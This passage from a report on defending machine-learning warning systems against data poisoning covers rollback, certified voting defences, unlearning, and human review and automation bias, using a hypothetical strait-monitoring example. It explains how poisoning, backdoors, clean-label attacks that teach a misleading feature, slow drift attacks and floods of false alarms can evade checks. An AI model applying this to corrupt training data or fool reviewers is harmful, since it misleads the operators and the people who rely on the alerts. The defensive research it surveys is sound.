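A waiting period before training stops attacks that need a quick result. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism quickly, so a system that waited a day and then read each article again would avoid much of it. Staff can still use new reports in the current risk score while keeping them out of the training data until the waiting period ends. However, a false report can still distort the current score, and the model learns about real changes later. The waiting period only delays an adversary who can keep a false story in circulation for longer than the period lasts.

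Before relying on a new model, operators can also run it alongside the previous one on the same traffic and check it on a "golden" set of attacks and normal cases that it must classify correctly. Bursztein suggests both steps, and Securelist, a website of the security company Kaspersky, gives similar advice.

Comparing each version only with the previous one catches a sudden shift, such as one caused by a mass reporting campaign, but can miss a gradual one. If each update raises a threshold by 1%, no single comparison looks alarming, yet after 100 updates the threshold is 2.7 times as high. Comparing the current version with a copy frozen before the shift began shows the total change. In the strait, a frozen copy of the ship counter with its threshold still at 15 would have raised an alert on day 24, when the count reached 16.

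Legitimate growth in traffic would also trigger alerts from the frozen copy, so someone has to find out why the two versions disagree and decide when to replace the old one. Replacing it too soon makes the adversary's changes part of the trusted reference.

### Rolling back a bad update

If a check fails after training, the operator can return to a saved copy of the model. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence based on this for models that learn from successive batches of data without keeping the old examples. The adversary in this study could alter only one batch, knew nothing about the model or the other batches, and used ordinary image distortions such as blur.

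One such batch damaged what the model had learned earlier and made it worse at learning from later, clean batches. The same poisoned images did not harm performance on the other classes when a model was trained on all the data together. Training on batches in sequence can also break a common assumption behind outlier filters, that most of the data is clean. An adversary may supply an entire small batch, leaving no clean examples to make the poisoned ones stand out.

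One defence saves the network's weights before each batch, trains on the batch, and measures how much each layer's responses have changed. If the change grows faster from layer to layer than it did for a clean batch, the defence restores the saved weights and skips the new batch. It sets its threshold from one early batch that the operator assumes is clean, so an adversary who is present from the start can corrupt the threshold.

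*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how much a system loses by updating cautiously. Its system retrains only when it detects drift, has enough labels and can measure a loss of accuracy. A retrained model must then pass a two-stage trial before it fully replaces the old one. If it fails, the system rolls back and pauses retraining. The paper compares this system with six simpler policies on 13 data streams, scoring each by its correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks.

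The cautious system retrained before a real change had begun only an eighth to a third as often as a policy that retrained at every drift alarm. But its overall result was worse on most of the streams where the start of the change was known. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. On a stream with temporarily corrupted data, the system rolled back as designed but still did worse than policies that simply retrained. Caution helped when the penalty for retraining was higher, but the system beat all the main simple policies on only four streams, each within a limited range of penalties.

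Sadeghian and colleagues tested natural change and faulty data, not an adversary, so the results show the drawbacks of rollback better than its value against poisoning. An adversary could also deliberately trigger the pause that follows a rollback, as with the averaging detector's limit on false alarms. Ending the pause when the data looks clean again may help. In a stream the researchers added after the main tests, this let the system resume learning, while a fixed waiting period did not.

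### Guarantees from voting

Filters and trials make poisoning harder but do not rule it out. A certified defence includes a proof that a given output would stay the same even if an adversary had poisoned up to a stated number of training examples.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains such a guarantee by splitting the training data into groups, training a model on each, and letting the models vote. A false example can corrupt only the model trained on its group, so it can switch at most one vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models classify a ship as a fishing boat and 30 as a warship. After 19 false examples, the vote is still at least 51 to 49 for fishing boat, so the adversary needs at least 20 to change the answer.

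For handwritten digits, with a standard training set of 60,000 images, the guarantee covered at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted false images. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, it covered at least half against nine false images, less than 0.02% of the training data. A tenth false image wouldn't necessarily change an answer, but the guarantee would then cover fewer than half of the test images.

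Splitting the data also leaves each model with only a small part of it to learn from. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applied the idea to networks of linked items, such as records of which ships have met at sea. When the adversary could alter both labels and links, the method could split the sparse data into only about ten groups and gave hardly any usable guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

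*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtained much stronger guarantees for some types of model by analyzing the models themselves instead of assuming that one false example corrupts a model's vote. With this method, splitting the data more finely made little difference to the typical guarantee on CIFAR-10. The method covers only false labels.

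*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes a method for computing a limit on the harm a poisoning attack can do. No attack of the kind it covers can exceed the limit, but the method may fail to certify a model that is safe. Engineers might get stronger guarantees by combining it with voting.

There may be little room for a general method much better than voting defences. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), these defences are already within a constant factor of the best possible if the conjecture is true and engineers use the learner that needs the least data. Progress would then have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

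### Limiting an attack by time

A guarantee against nine false examples is of little use when anyone can publish thousands of articles. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) instead assumed a limit on how long the attack lasts. They trained a separate model on each month of HuffPost headlines and had the latest 24 models vote on which section a headline belonged to. An attack that lasts six months can corrupt at most six votes, however many false headlines it contains.

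For a sizeable share of headlines, the guarantee covered attacks lasting up to about six to nine months. The guarantee assumes that the adversary can't backdate a headline. Training each model on more than one month of news weakens the protection, because one false headline then enters the training data of several models. If each model used 12 months of news, a one-month attack could corrupt 12 of the 24 votes.

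Using older data had very different effects on different subjects. The table shows how often a single model chose the right section.

| Training data | All sections | World News | Politics | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest month | 54% | 59% | 62% | 52% |
| Latest 6 months | 53% | 37% | 55% | 59% |
| Latest 12 months | 53% | 26% | 54% | 62% |

The average hardly changed, but accuracy on World News fell by more than half. Part of the drop may be due to editors changing how they used the site's sections, since most sections were active in only some of the months. Still, a warning system handles material more like World News than Travel, and an operator who looked only at the average would miss the drop.

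Voting across months can also delay a response to real change. If a new kind of patrol boat appears in the strait and all the older models misclassify it in the same way, the newer models will take about a year to outvote them. Voting that overrules six months of false reports would also overrule six months of accurate ones. An adversary who owns a news agency can also keep publishing false reports for longer than nine months.

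### Removing poison afterwards

Retraining without the false data repairs a model only if the operator has found all of it. Suppose the coastguard deletes everything from station 7 without knowing that the intruders also controlled station 12. The new model will learn the same falsehood from station 12's reports. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) studies this problem with backdoors in image classifiers, where undiscovered poison can put the trigger back into a newly trained model. It presents a way to weaken the trigger in the existing model, using the poisoned examples the operator has found.

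Machine unlearning techniques remove the influence of chosen examples without full retraining. *MUBox* (2025) tested several of them on poisoned image classifiers, assuming that the owner had already identified the poisoned data. Their effectiveness varied widely with the type of attack and its settings. One technique preserved the model's normal accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled images but not when removing 5,000. Hershkovitz considers such remedies "immature and costly".

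*A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack that makes false examples even harder to remove from a trained model. The attacker chooses examples whose deletion causes a large error in the unlearning calculation. This error exceeds the permitted limit, so the operator has to retrain the model, which unlearning was meant to avoid.

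## Human review of outputs

Staff may still catch false data that the filters miss. They can check a learning system at three points. They can label incoming data, for example by deciding whether a new radar track belongs to a warship or a trawler. They can approve or reject a new version of the model before it goes into use. They can also review a finished output, such as the morning's risk score, before anyone acts on it. Most experiments on human review concern finished outputs, but the clearest mathematical result concerns labels.

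### Correct labels and chosen examples

Suppose an adversary can send ship tracks to the strait system, but an honest expert labels every track correctly. A warship's track can then never enter the training data as a "fishing boat", though the adversary still chooses which tracks the expert sees. Wang and colleagues included correct labelling in their analysis of input filters and proved that it stops some attacks completely but hardly hinders others.

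If warships are faster than the average ship and fishing boats are slower, every correctly labelled example raises a linear model's weight on speed. The adversary then can't teach the model that slow ships are warships, just as it can't when a tight slab filter is in place.

But the adversary can train the model to use a second, misleading feature. Suppose a rare hull marking is coded as 1 if present and 0 if not, and the model starts with a weight of 1 on speed and 0 on the marking. The adversary sends in tracks of marked fishing boats that travel just below average speed, with a scaled speed of −0.1. Each correct label lowers the weight on the marking ten times as much as it raises the weight on speed. When the speed weight reaches 1.2, the marking's weight is −2. A marked warship with a scaled speed of +1.5 now scores 1.2 × 1.5 − 2 = −0.2, so the model classifies it as a fishing boat.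 The model classifies unmarked ships exactly as before.

Wang and colleagues gave general conditions for both outcomes. The attack works quickly if correctly labelled examples can push the weights straight towards the adversary's target, with pushes of every size from some maximum down to almost nothing. It is impossible if all available pushes fit inside a convex region (one with no dents or holes) that contains nothing in the target's direction. In other cases the attack may be quick, slow or impossible. They didn't test this defence experimentally because they had no suitable way to label the data.

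Experts who review one track at a time have no reason to object to the marked boats, because every label is correct. They would be more likely to notice the manipulation if the software also showed changes in the mix of examples, such as a sudden run of marked boats from one source.

### Approving an update

People who approve model updates usually rely on test scores. The marked-boat attack wouldn't lower those scores unless the test set included a marked warship. Even a visible change may not look like an attack, because errors from poisoned forecasts resemble ordinary model drift, as Hershkovitz points out.

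Frequent updates make the approver's job harder. If the strait system retrains every night, the approver sees 365 updates a year, nearly all of them harmless. Experiments with radiologists suggest that a run of good results can affect a reviewer's judgment.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It causes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss something because the machine didn't flag it.

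Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

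| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The run of correct suggestions resembles the strategy of an adversary who tells the truth until the system's users trust it. But the experiment tested ordinary error. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, and nobody had tampered with the mammograms, so a careful reader could still find the right answer. The system was also imaginary, and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong, far more than an adversary hiding one flotilla would need.

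Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, the share of scans called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable.

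Security decisions have received less attention. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify ten aircraft as belonging to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, so this study also tested ordinary error.

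People with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. These figures include changes for the better, so they measure reliance on the advice rather than mistakes.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the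 estimated chance of switching to it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets took the test three years after the public did and scored higher in the practice rounds (77% against 52%), although the estimates adjust for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so it is a poor measure of distrust.

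The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). This is sensible when the tests predict performance well. But a system with a backdoor passes ordinary tests, so a poisoned system could also be truthfully described as extensively tested.

The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something that the adviser had missed. An adversary who hides a flotilla relies on that kind of error. The risk score stays low and no alert appears, so the analyst has no particular output to question.

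Cadets are also not intelligence analysts. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a figure from mammography can't predict how analysts would treat a risk score.

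There is even less evidence on language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias worse, but found no studies that tested this directly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a related finding from office work, that people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

### Tests with deliberately false data

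Researchers in aviation and shipping have tested how people respond to deliberate manipulation of a live feed. Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, put 30 student pilots through three simulated flights and falsified some of the readings without setting off an alarm. False distances and headings led the aircraft towards the wrong airport on one flight and towards the wrong runway in bad weather on another. On the third, the displayed airspeed dropped to zero after take-off.

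The pilots took an average of 47 seconds to respond, and the most advanced group was about ten seconds faster than the beginners. All 30 seem to have assumed at first that an instrument had failed. More experienced pilots handled the flights better, but pilots at every level knew little about false satellite signals.

Mistaking a false signal for a broken instrument matters because the two call for different responses. In the strait, a technician who blames the receiver will replace it, but the new one will pick up the same false signal, and nobody will think to check what the system has already learned from the old receiver's data.

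The simulator couldn't falsify the moving map, which kept showing the aircraft's true position and so made the attack easier to detect. In other respects the test was harder than real flying, because the pilots had no air traffic controllers or backup systems. In two of the flights, the simulator also falsified the airspeed, which aircraft normally measure from air pressure rather than satellite signals. The simulated instruments did not learn from the false data, so the study did not test whether pilots would notice a baseline that had shifted.

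### What a reviewer's day looks like

Reviewers also have to find the false data among a much larger number of false alarms. Suppose 10,000 items reach the strait system in a day and 10 of them are poisoned. An automatic screen catches 90% of the poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The reviewers receive 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones, and they do not see the tenth poisoned item.

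Only about 9 of the 109 alerts, or one in twelve, flag poisoned items, even though the screen sounds accurate. Reviewing all the alerts at five minutes each takes about nine hours. If the reviewers recognise 80% of the poisoned items and wrongly reject 10% of the honest ones, they remove about 7 poisoned items and 10 honest ones.

The table shows what happens when the screen or the attack changes.

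| Poisoned items | Poison caught by the screen | Honest items flagged | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 109 | 8% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 110 | 9% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 19 | 47% |
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 101 | 0.9% |

Reducing false alarms greatly lightens the reviewers' workload, while detecting more of the poisoned data barely changes it. An adversary can add false alarms by sending unusual but harmless items. With 500 of these in the queue, the reviewers would face 609 alerts, of which 1.5% would be real.

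People react to such a load in two ways that both help the adversary. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people under heavy mental load are especially likely to accept automated advice without checking it. A tired reviewer may therefore dismiss the screen's alerts and accept the risk score.

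### A slow shift, one output at a time

Suppose the strait's risk score normally varies by about 5 points from day to day, and an adversary lowers it by 0.2 points a day. After 100 days the score is 20 points too low. An analyst who compares each morning's score with the previous one will never see the change, because a daily drop of 0.2 points is much smaller than the usual variation.

Counterfeit satellite signals can take over a ship's receiver and gradually shift the position it reports without anyone readily noticing, according to the Nautical Institute's *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing*. In 2013, a team from UT Austin used a briefcase-sized transmitter to demonstrate this on a yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. The autopilot slowly turned the yacht to port to correct an error that didn't exist.

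Averages over longer periods make such a shift visible. The attack makes each 30-day average of the strait's risk score 6 points lower than the previous one. If the daily variations are independent, chance alone would typically make two such averages differ by only about 1.3 points. A monthly comparison would therefore show the fall quite clearly, but not its cause, since the strait may really have become calmer. Comparing the model with a frozen copy can show whether the model has changed, but not whether the incoming reports are false, because both receive the same reports.

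### Reading the same sources

To find out why the score has changed, an analyst needs information that the adversary hasn't influenced. Suppose the system accepts 10 of every 100 false reports, and an analyst working from separate sources would accept 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2 of the 100 get past both. But if the analyst checks each report by searching the same pages that misled the system, all 10 may get through, and the review would then only make people more confident in them.

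Hershkovitz warns that analysts and AI systems can share the same distortions because both now draw on many of the same resources, such as Wikipedia and scientific collections. If a planted page has already influenced a risk score and the analyst's own research, a language model asked to check the score may rely on that page too.

Balakrishnan and colleagues want analysts to compare model outputs with one another as data points, not treat them as finished intelligence. If a false story appears only in the news, disagreement between a model trained on radar tracks and one trained on news articles could expose it, whereas three models trained on the same news would probably make the same error.

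In the simulated flights, pilots who compared the falsified display with the map could see that they were off course. Real crews often skip that check. MarineLink's *GPS Spoofing and the Potential Perils to Ships at Sea* notes that fixing the ship's position by another method would expose any significant deception, but that people now rely on GPS too much to question it. Its example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground in 1995 in what the article calls a case of accidental spoofing.

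### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Analysts can write down their own estimate before seeing the risk score. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. It also reports that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but help when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. If three radar tracks raised the score, a link to them is therefore likely to be more useful than a well-written paragraph about regional tension.

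Committing to an answer before seeing advice doesn't remove the bias. The cadets and the members of the public had all done this, and some still switched to a wrong answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who read mammograms and then reconsidered their readings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. They may have become more confident without looking at the image again.

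Analysts' recorded estimates can also help detect slow poisoning. If the gap between their estimates and the system's score widens month after month, either the analysts or the system must be drifting. The comparison works only if the analysts draw on separate sources and don't rely on their memory of yesterday's score. Making it takes time, so an operator might reserve it for one region or one day a week.

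### Testing the reviewers

A test with 20 planted ship tracks gives only a rough measure of how well analysts catch false data. If they find 18, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If they find 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%.

Some of the tests should include planted cases that produce no alert. If every planted case produces one, the results don't measure errors of omission. The team could remove a known flotilla from one feed in a test copy, leave it visible on radar, and see whether anyone questions the low score.

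Exercises can also test what people do once they suspect a problem. Hershkovitz calls for wargames in which AI outputs are plausible but unreliable, and for research on how organisations respond to suspected poisoning. *Enhancing navigator competence by demonstrating maritime cyber security* describes a simpler form of training that uses a practical demonstration to show how an attack can distort what a ship's navigator sees.

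The best evidence that preparation helps comes from *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (2026). Sixty-one qualified seafarers steered a simulated ship through the Istanbul Strait while the researchers falsified its satellite position. The group briefed on cyber threats beforehand relied less on the main electronic display, checked other sources more often, performed better overall and completed more safe passages than the group given a routine briefing. Each participant made a single run, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra vigilance would last through months of uneventful watches.

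Some exercises should contain no manipulation, because staff who learn to suspect every output can do as much harm as staff who trust them all. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the answer.
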